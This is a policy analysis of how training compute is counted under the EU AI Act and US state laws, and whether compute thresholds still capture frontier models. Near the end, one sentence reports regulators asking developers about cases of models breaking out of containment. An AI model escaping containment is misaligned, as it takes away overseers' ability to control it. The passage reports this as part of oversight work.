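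The methods also differ in whether they count repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6. Chip records can include this extra third, but the rule of six leaves it out. The Commission lets developers exclude it because repeating the calculations saves memory but doesn't change what the model learns.

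With reinforcement learning, the rule of six can instead undercount computation, because it leaves out the work of generating attempts, including those the developer discards. If a developer generates four attempts for every one it trains on, the rule counts only 43 percent of the total.

Chip records would include the discarded attempts. But when a chip runs two processes at once, its utilization figure doesn't show how much each one used. And if a developer buys generated text from another company's closed model, it may not know how many chips were used or how many parameters the model has.

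Erben and colleagues would therefore make developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, this mean is within about 18 percent of each. A much larger gap could mean a developer had missed something. The study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. If the two estimates were 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be just above the European threshold and the harmonic mean just below it. The Commission requires only one estimate.

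### Including computation by default

A list of training methods soon goes out of date, so Erben and colleagues propose a general principle. Developers would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the deployed model, unless there is a clear reason to leave it out. Two questions decide the unclear cases:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
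2. Does it create inputs for this particular model that depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts. To limit paperwork, developers wouldn't have to track minor techniques in detail if together they made up less than 20 percent of the total, although a regulator could still ask about them.

The study tests the principle on AlphaGo Zero. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training the network on that move took about 10^11. Counting the training alone would leave out 99.8 percent of the computation. The search counts under the second question because the games depended on how well the network played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different one. The same reasoning applies to the attempts that language models generate during reinforcement learning.

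Auxiliary models, which help to train another model, are a harder case. The study's example is Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B that the Allen Institute for AI trained further. In one stage, the developers collected answers to prompts from their own model and several outside models. Another model graded the answers, and the developers paired good answers with worse ones. A frozen copy of their model then calculated its probability of giving each answer. The developers trained the model to favor the better answer in each pair, using those probabilities as a baseline.

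Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation that produced the prompts, answers and grades, because other developers could reuse them. They would count the training itself and the frozen copy's calculations, which are of no use for training other models. Those two steps raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 but took only about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model, so they make no practical difference to the total. Erben and colleagues point out that training with so little computation could still greatly improve one particular ability, so they would let a regulator ask for details.

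| Computation | Commission's guidelines | SB 53 | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Counted unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Training a separate teacher or reward model | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Failed research experiments | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out |
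| Testing the finished model | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out |

The main disagreement is about synthetic data. Erben and colleagues compare generating it to preparing any other dataset, because developers can store the data and use it for many models. They acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the recital.

### Teachers, discarded data and reward models

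In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone, so the student learns more from each operation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Meta used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models, with the much larger Behemoth as the teacher.

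The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, which avoids two practical problems. A teacher can have many student models, so adding its full training compute to each one would count the same operations repeatedly. Splitting the compute between them would require knowing in advance how many students there will be. But the exemption also leaves out much of the compute that made the student capable.

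Running the teacher also takes compute, and it can take more than training the student. By the rule of six, training a student with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. If a teacher with 300 billion active parameters processes all the same text, its forward passes take another 9 × 10^24. The total exceeds 10^25, though most of the operations took place in the teacher. The Commission's general rule seems to count the teacher's forward passes, because they contribute to the student's abilities and the exemption covers only the teacher's training.

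Erben and colleagues also list this kind of distillation as something to count. The answer to their second question is less clear, because a teacher's predictions for a fixed text don't depend on the student's current state, and another student could often reuse them. Erben and colleagues describe distillation as a problem that needs more work.

Generated data that a developer throws away causes a different difficulty. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts all 100, because the developer needed them to find the best ones. The total therefore depends on how selective the developer is. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates the data, and the developer wants a trillion tokens of it:

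| Share of the generated text that the developer keeps | Operations to generate it |
|---|---|
| All | 2 × 10^23 |
| One in 10 | 2 × 10^24 |
| One in 100 | 2 × 10^25 |

In the last case, generating the data alone takes twice as much computation as the European threshold. Stricter selection probably improves the data, but nobody would expect a hundredfold increase in computation to make it a hundred times better. The Commission also doesn't count computation used for failed data-generation experiments if the developer discards all the results. When a batch yields only a few usable examples, it can be hard to tell whether the experiment failed or succeeded under very strict selection.

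Developers may also lack the information they need to count the compute behind synthetic data. UltraFeedback is a public collection of graded answers from 17 models, and the companies behind many of those models haven't disclosed how much compute they use. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate data for phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Models now also filter and grade data, and Kimi K2's developers had models create practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring rules. It isn't obvious how much of this counts as "synthetic data generation."

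Reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, raise the same problem as teacher models. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train them, even though their quality limits what reinforcement learning can achieve and training one may involve generating and grading millions of answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

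Erben and colleagues argue that even complete records wouldn't show how much of a reward model's compute to count, because nobody knows how to convert an improvement that came from the reward model into a share of the compute used to train it. They would count an auxiliary model's training only if it and the main model learn together, each improving in response to the other.

### Models that never stop training

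Regulators must also decide when to start and stop counting. The European Commission starts with the main pre-training run and treats anything the developer does to the model afterward, including updates after release, as part of the same model. This goes further than recital 111, which refers to methods used before deployment, although each update does happen before the updated version is released.

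Suppose a developer releases a model after 8 × 10^24 operations and then uses 3 × 10^23 a month to keep it up to date. The total passes the 10^25 threshold in the seventh month. The model may have changed very little that month, and it could already have become much more capable in the second month. The Commission asks developers to estimate the total before pre-training begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use. Once developers expect to cross the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

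Pre-training takes months of planning, but a company may decide on a round of reinforcement learning much later, after seeing what competitors have released. One of the best arguments for compute thresholds was that developers know the total in advance, and this argument is weaker when much of the training comes after release. For models in continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notice when they commit to a program they expect to exceed the threshold within a set period.

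The count is harder still when a developer trains separate models from one base. A developer might pre-train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, then spend 3 × 10^24 turning one copy into a coding assistant and the same amount turning another into a research assistant. Each assistant would take 9 × 10^24 operations to make, but both together would take 1.2 × 10^25, because they share the pre-training. The Commission regards all of this as development of the same model, which would suggest using the larger figure. Its annex on counting covers how to add up the compute for models that a developer merges, but not how to count it for copies that stay separate.

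For some combined models, the choice of counting rule changes the compute total tenfold. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 operations, the Commission adds up their compute to get 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, 10^25, because combining models often adds little to what the best one could already do.

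### A model that crosses only when everything counts

Consider a hypothetical model that takes 7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The developer uses another 1.5 × 10^24 to generate training data, which it keeps private. Any two of these amounts add up to less than the European threshold of 10^25, but all three together exceed it.

| What counts | Total operations | Above 10^25? |
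|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| All three | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

The last result follows from the Commission's guidelines. Under the proposal from Erben and colleagues, the total for the same model would be 9 × 10^24 if other developers could reuse the generated data. The Commission would reach that figure if the data were publicly accessible, because it can be impossible to tell such data apart from other public text.

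The full count is also only 5 percent above the threshold. With the permitted error of 30 percent, the true figure could be from about 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. The model's status therefore depends on both the definition of training and an estimate too imprecise to reliably show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

### The one-third test for modified models

Under a separate test in the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the legal provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

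The European Commission chose a relative test because a large model takes more computation than a small one to train on the same amount of new data. It expected few modifications to meet the test at first, and more as developers used more post-training.

DeepSeek's results show how much a modification can achieve far below this level. A third of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero took about 2 to 6 percent of that amount, yet it made the model about five times as accurate on AIME.

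DeepSeek was modifying its own model, so the test didn't apply to it. If another company had done the same work, the numerical test probably wouldn't have made it the provider of the new model. But that test is only an indication of whether a modification meets the Commission's underlying criterion, a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A fivefold rise in accuracy on a difficult exam might well meet that criterion, even if the modification fell below the numerical threshold.

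A company can do a lot of further training on a large model without meeting the test. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so another company could train the model further with 1.2 × 10^25 and stay below the limit, even though that is more than enough compute to put a new model in the systemic-risk category. If Meta hadn't published the information needed to estimate the original figure, the limit would be only 3.3 × 10^24.

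The invented model in the table would be treated differently if two unrelated companies made it. Suppose one does the pre-training and generates the data, and the other adds the reinforcement learning. The first company's total is 8.5 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold. The second company's 2 × 10^24 is less than 30 percent of the original compute, so it doesn't meet the one-third test. Neither company would be presumed to have made a model with systemic risk, even though the finished model took 1.05 × 10^25 operations and would be over the threshold if a single company had made it.

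### Why a complete total isn't enough

If every stage counts, developers no longer leave out half of a model's training on the grounds that it came after pre-training. But every operation still counts equally, regardless of how much it improves the model. An operation used to teach a model to solve difficult problems counts the same as one used to make it slightly better at predicting ordinary text, or one used to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety training from the count, because it's often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

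A law could give some operations more weight than others. To bring R1-Zero up to the European threshold, each operation of reinforcement learning would have to count as roughly 100 to 330 operations of pre-training. But that weight wouldn't fit a model with much more reinforcement learning, because the returns to reinforcement learning fall as more of it is used. If xAI used about 2.5 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning for Grok 4, a weight of 100 would count them as 2.5 × 10^28, fifty times the estimated compute for the whole model. The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how good the pre-trained model and the reward model are. Epoch AI thinks researchers understand these interactions too poorly to build a reliable weighted measure, and its estimates of training compute add pre-training and post-training together without weights.

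## Do the existing lines still pick out the right models?

By early 2025, the EU AI Act's training compute threshold of 10^25 operations covered some models that were no longer among the most advanced and left out some that were. GPT-4o was probably above the threshold and DeepSeek-R1 was below it, yet R1 solved 80 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam and GPT-4o solved 12 percent. A threshold low enough to cover R1 would also cover GPT-4o.

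The Act's systemic-risk category is for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the compute threshold can be judged by how well it picks them out. The capability standard rises whenever a better model comes out, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until the European Commission changes it.

### Counting the models above 10^25

Reports in spring 2026 gave conflicting totals for the models above the threshold, including 12 and more than 30. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models trained with an estimated 10^25 operations or more. They come from 12 developers, so the lower figure may be a count of companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. The only EU developer is Mistral, a French company with two models on the list.

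Most of the estimates are rough because few developers publish their compute. Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Six of the 33 are within 20 percent of the threshold, so an error of the size the Commission allows could put those models on either side. Epoch AI also names 22 other models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out.

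When a developer gives no details, Epoch often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. It takes models with known compute, fits a curve relating compute to scores on each test, and finds the amount of compute that would match the new model's scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it already knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the 10^25 threshold.

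This method overestimates the compute of efficient models, so the list may overstate how well compute matches ability. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, but it includes o1 on the list because OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

The list also differs from the set of models that the EU regulates. It covers the whole world, so it includes Chinese models that may not be on sale in Europe. It also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch made its estimate. The list is well out of date, too. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two models a month above the threshold in 2024. If they kept up that pace after mid-2025, the total would have reached about 70 by December 2026.

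Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. There were 33 in mid-2025, so reaching the low end would take fewer than two new models a month, which is no faster than the 2024 pace. Reaching the high end would take six or seven a month.

Many of these models are old or were never among the leaders. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and Inflection-2 took an estimated 1.0 × 10^25. Both are far behind the most advanced models of 2026. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, 14 took no more than 3 × 10^25. A developer can contest the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, but only model by model, and each case takes up both the developer's and the Commission's time. Erben and colleagues conclude that the threshold covers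 too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk.

### Capable models below 10^25

DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1 on several tests when it came out, is the clearest example of a leading model that fell below the European threshold. Its pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and Epoch AI's early estimate for the reinforcement learning would bring the total to about 4 × 10^24. DeepSeek's own figures imply a total of only about 3.6 × 10^24, even if every chip-hour after pre-training produced as many operations as one during pre-training. R1 was therefore at between a third and two-fifths of the threshold.

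R1 stays below 10^25 even if we count the answers that DeepSeek's models generated for its training, as the Commission's guidelines would. To reach that line, a model of R1's size would have had to generate nearly 90 trillion tokens, about six times the amount of text in R1's pre-training. R1 is therefore evidence against using total training compute as a trigger, not just against counting pre-training alone.

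DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August. By then OpenAI had released o3 and xAI had released Grok 4, so R1 no longer matched the most advanced models. The threshold missed R1 in the months when R1 best fitted the definition, but the threshold had no legal force then. If a developer now matched the most advanced models with training compute below the threshold, its model would escape the presumption while the duties are in force.

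To catch companies that under-report their compute, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared total. This check would have flagged R1. Investigators would probably have found an efficient model and no hidden training run, but they would still have learned that a model below the threshold could compete with the leaders.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models (o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) are probably below the threshold too, because of their size.

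There is less evidence about models from 2026, since the best-known developers seldom publish their compute totals. An exception is the developer of Thomson, a pair of models intended for "sovereign AI," meaning AI under a country's own control. *Thomson* (2026) estimates that training the larger model took 4.6 × 10^23 operations, about 5 percent of the threshold. Training used 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, which could have performed at most 7.1 × 10^23 operations in that time. This upper limit doesn't depend on how efficiently the chips ran, and it is also far below the threshold, so errors in the estimate would not put the model over it.

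Thomson's count may not include everything that made the model capable. The paper's full title refers to "continual learning of frontier models," which suggests that the developers started from an existing model. If so, much of the model's ability came from someone else's pre-training, and the Commission's one-third test for modified models would determine who is legally responsible for the resulting model.

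ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. The former US executive order had a separate threshold for biological models, which ESM3 exceeded tenfold, but Europe had no equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway. ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose, which isn't obvious for a model that works with proteins. Still, ESM3 shows that a specialized model's risk can have little to do with how its compute compares with a large language model's.

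### Why updates pull in opposite directions

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art," and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant changes. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 operations cheaper, so more developers can afford them, and a regulator with limited staff may want to raise the threshold.

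The argument from algorithms is easy to put into numbers. To keep covering the same level of ability, the threshold would have to halve about every nine months, at the rate of progress cited in Heim's law-journal article:

T = 10^25 / 2^(m/9)

Here m is the number of months since December 2023, when the Parliament and Council agreed on the Act. By January 2025, T would have fallen to 3.7 × 10^24, almost exactly R1's total. By December 2026 it would be about 6 × 10^23, a little above Thomson's.

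A threshold that low would cover many models. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number of models that were probably above 10^23 at 324 or more. Most were far from the frontier, and more than half weren't notable enough for Epoch's main dataset, which selects models for reasons such as high citation counts or heavy use. A threshold of 6 × 10^23 would exclude some of these models but still cover many small companies, which compute thresholds were supposed to spare.

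The nine-month figure is also uncertain. To measure how much a new technique helps, researchers have to train models with and without it, which is extremely expensive at the scale of the leading models. Erben and colleagues ask whether the enforcement authorities could pay for such experiments themselves. The research behind the figure also predates reasoning models, so it doesn't capture gains like R1's.

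Erben and colleagues give two reasons to raise the threshold. First, a regulator can examine only so many models thoroughly, and they think the 10 to 20 most advanced would be the most useful to examine. Second, a model with a given ability may pose less risk once people have built defenses against that ability or can use other AI models for protection. How much these defenses reduce the risk will depend on the danger. Software companies can often fix a security flaw within days of learning about it, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

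The leading models' training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. To keep its 2023 position relative to those models, the Commission's threshold would have to be 125 times higher after three years, at about 1.3 × 10^27. A threshold that followed the same level of ability would be 6 × 10^23, which is lower by a factor of about 2,000.

The choice between them depends on what the threshold is for, and Erben and colleagues leave that question to policymakers. If regulators want early notice of what the newest models can do, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train the leading models. If they want to cover every model that has reached a certain level of ability, it should fall as algorithms improve. The Act's definition favors the first aim because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But a model that could help an amateur make a weapon in 2025 can still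 do so in 2027, even if much better models exist by then.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it twice a year. They also describe a moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25. This calculation uses Grok 4 because the leading companies haven't published totals for their late-2026 models.

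| Threshold | Operations | DeepSeek-R1 (about 3.5 × 10^24) | GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | Models at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered for better algorithms, December 2026 | 6 × 10^23 | Covered | Covered | Covered | 25 |
| Current EU threshold | 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | 25 |
| One-tenth of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | 6 |
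| Recommended by Erben and colleagues | 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | 2 |

The last column counts only the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate, and the list doesn't include Grok 4. The two models above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove most of the older models, but it would still miss R1. A model could have nearly thirty times as much training compute as R1 and still fall outside the presumption. Erben and colleagues accept this because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so their proposal relies heavily on someone noticing models like R1.

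A threshold of 10^26 would soon cover more models than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want regulators to focus on. Epoch AI forecasts that, on current trends, about 30 notable models will have exceeded it by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. The forecast projects the size of each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of the run, and assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010.

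Those numbers depend strongly on investment. Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which spending levels off once the current data centers are finished, has about 10 models above 10^26 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. The aggressive scenario has about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. All three scenarios leave out models that Epoch wouldn't consider notable, and they count a pre-trained model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a single model. A law that treated each version separately would cover more. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, so the number of models it covers would grow similarly.

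A moving threshold would keep the number of regulated models much steadier. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 is 11 notable models with more than a tenth of the largest model's compute, with 3 in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. Because companies sell a model for more than a year, the number under regulation at any time would be higher than these annual counts unless models dropped out of the category as the threshold rose.

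But a threshold tied to the largest run can jump, excluding models that haven't changed. At the start of 2025, the largest total on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^25 operations, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which would have put a moving threshold at 5 × 10^24. R1 would have been slightly below even that. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The threshold would have risen ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would all have fallen below it.

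It seems odd that one company could release its competitors from their duties by spending more on training. The largest run also needn't produce the best model. Transformer reports that people didn't judge Grok 4 to be markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. To reduce such jumps, Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall trend in leading models' compute instead of the single largest run. With fivefold growth a year, the largest run would have gone from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 in July 2025 to about 5 × 10^27 by December 2026. One-tenth of that is 5 × 10^26, so Grok 4 would now be right at the threshold. This projection assumes steady growth, but OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

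Like Hooker's percentile, either kind of moving threshold would leave a developer unsure before training whether its model would be covered.

Twice-yearly reviews would let people weigh the evidence instead of following a formula. Reviewers would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. In a mid-2025 review, R1 would have been strong evidence for lowering the threshold and the 33 models above it would have been a reason to raise it, but the review itself wouldn't have settled which mattered more.

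### The push to revise the European threshold

The political pressure has mostly been for a higher threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, published by the news service MLex in July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Epoch AI's list suggests that Mistral stood to gain, since the estimates for Mistral Large (1.1 × 10^25 operations) and Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10^25) are both above the current threshold and well below 10^26.

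According to Bertuzzi, some outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets developers contest the presumption, so these experts presumably wanted a clearer or easier procedure. Their support for a revision doesn't necessarily mean they wanted a higher threshold.

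The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, which changes details of an existing law and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on September 18, 2025, and preferred to keep the threshold question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

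By February 2026, a review of the compute threshold seemed to be among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which describes an internal note seen by MLex. It lists systemic-risk criteria as a lower priority, though it was unclear whether this ruled them out for 2026. If these are the criteria for designating models below the threshold, the Commission was putting off work on the route it could use to cover a model like R1.

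Updating the threshold was on the list of priorities, but in April Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months, just as the rules became enforceable.

The EU amended the AI Act that summer but kept the threshold. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that serve as safety components in regulated products, and changed dozens of other provisions. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so Article 51, which sets the threshold, is unchanged. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 27, still has a threshold of 10^25 operations.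 As of early December 2026, no delegated act appears to have changed it.

### Enforcement with the 2023 number

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine companies for breaking them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2026, as the start of enforcement. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described the change as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. A developer just above the outdated threshold could now be fined for neglecting the duties.

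The Act gives developers more time, until August 2, 2027, to make a model comply if it was on the European market before August 2, 2025. That applies to R1, Grok 4, and every model on Epoch AI's list that was on the European market by then. Most of the models the Commission can act on now are therefore newer ones, and there is no good public count of those.

Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, whatever the model's compute. Early signs of compliance with this duty are mixed. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 39 summaries in the first week of August and estimated that about 20 more were missing. That estimate leaves out models with a 2027 deadline.

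The Commission's first known steps haven't tested the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes requests for information that its AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in the fall of 2026. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment and what the companies had changed as a result. Both companies train very large models, which would probably be covered at 10^26 as well as at 10^25. A harder test would be a small developer just above the threshold that contests the presumption, or a model far below it that performs as well as the leading models.

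The scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026, can formally alert the Commission to models of the second kind. At its November meeting it discussed cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account of the meeting doesn't mention the compute threshold.

Any change would now need months to take effect. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that by another three. If the Commission sent them a new threshold in December 2026, it would take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, or in June with an extension, unless both said sooner that they wouldn't object. With twice-yearly reviews, one change might barely be in force before the next review began. At recent rates, the compute of the leading models more than doubles in six months,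 and better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result by more than a third.

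## Can rules cover companies instead of models?

A government that can't update a compute threshold fast enough could base its rules on AI companies, which change more slowly than their models. An entity-based rule covers any company that meets a condition such as spending or earning more than a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this should be the main way to decide who must follow rules for the most advanced AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that include a revenue test. But these laws are hybrids, because the revenue test matters only for "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

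### Spending as the trigger

The paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes sample wording for a law. The law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Only work on general-purpose models would count, meaning models the developer hopes or can foresee will handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is an example, and lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

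A trigger like this doesn't require anyone to decide which stage of training an operation belongs to. A model might cross the European threshold only if its reinforcement learning and its generated data both count, but the money spent on either one is research spending. The trigger also avoids some harder questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise, such as whether repeated operations count twice when a developer restarts a failed training run from a saved copy, and whether a new model trained below the threshold should be covered if it uses a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. With a compute threshold, states could answer such questions differently, so a model might fall under the rules in one state and not in the next.

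In their case against compute thresholds, they use "training compute" to mean only the computation before reinforcement learning and other post-training. Their argument that a threshold would miss gains from reinforcement learning therefore applies only to rules that count pre-training alone, which neither the EU nor California does. The questions about restarts and new designs, and their point that the same model performs better when it has longer to think, apply to total training compute as well.

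Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending test to need fewer updates. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and officials without technical training can follow those companies' spending more easily than their training methods. That seems right, although AI spending has also grown quickly, and any fixed dollar amount will eventually cover companies well behind the leaders.

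### Why the whole company matters

They argue more broadly that much of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A developer could fail to protect an algorithm that makes training far more efficient, and a foreign government could steal it and build powerful models. Or the developer could vet applicants badly and hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Duties that apply only to models wouldn't address either failure.

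Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but someone who combined them might get both the knowledge and the skill to use it. Similarly, hundreds of copies of a small model working in parallel might pose as much danger as one large model, even if the small model took little compute to train.

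American regulators already treat banks and insurers largely as whole companies, with requirements that depend partly on size, but they approve medicines one at a time. Once a medicine has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it riskier, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because developers keep running and changing their systems after release and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

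A company-based law can also avoid defining a "new model." Developers constantly adjust and combine models, and requiring a full safety report after every small change makes little sense. The law could require a company to report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in any of its systems. It could also require notice of big decisions between reports, whether the company describes them as releasing a new model or changing an old one.

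Ord raises a related problem: a company may never sell its best model. According to Ord, oversight under the EU AI Act begins only when the developer places a model on the European market, even if its training has already passed the compute threshold. A company could use each model to help train the next, for several rounds, without outsiders knowing how capable the latest one was. Ord thinks this may be a reason to favor entity-based rules, and sees great value in making companies disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

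A company trigger would make that kind of disclosure easier to require, but laws that select models by compute can also require it if they apply from the start of training, as the American state laws do.

### Three state laws with the same two tests

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, first defines developers by the models they train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting reinforcement learning and other later training. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates, the companies under common control with it, together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

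Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

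New York's original law used a different company test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The December version was closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. It applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment replaced this with a revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says reduced the number of companies with the heavier duties.

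The December version also covered distilled models. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a smaller model trained with the help of a frontier model, or on its outputs, also counted as a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. At 2024 prices of roughly $70 million to $125 million per 10^26 operations, $5 million bought about 4 to 7 × 10^24 operations. The clause could therefore have reached models with less than a tenth of the compute that the main test required.

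The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops that clause. It repeals the old article and defines a frontier model in the same words as California's law. It counts "material modifications" to an earlier model, but a student model trained from scratch isn't a modification of its teacher, so a distilled model now seems to qualify only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations.

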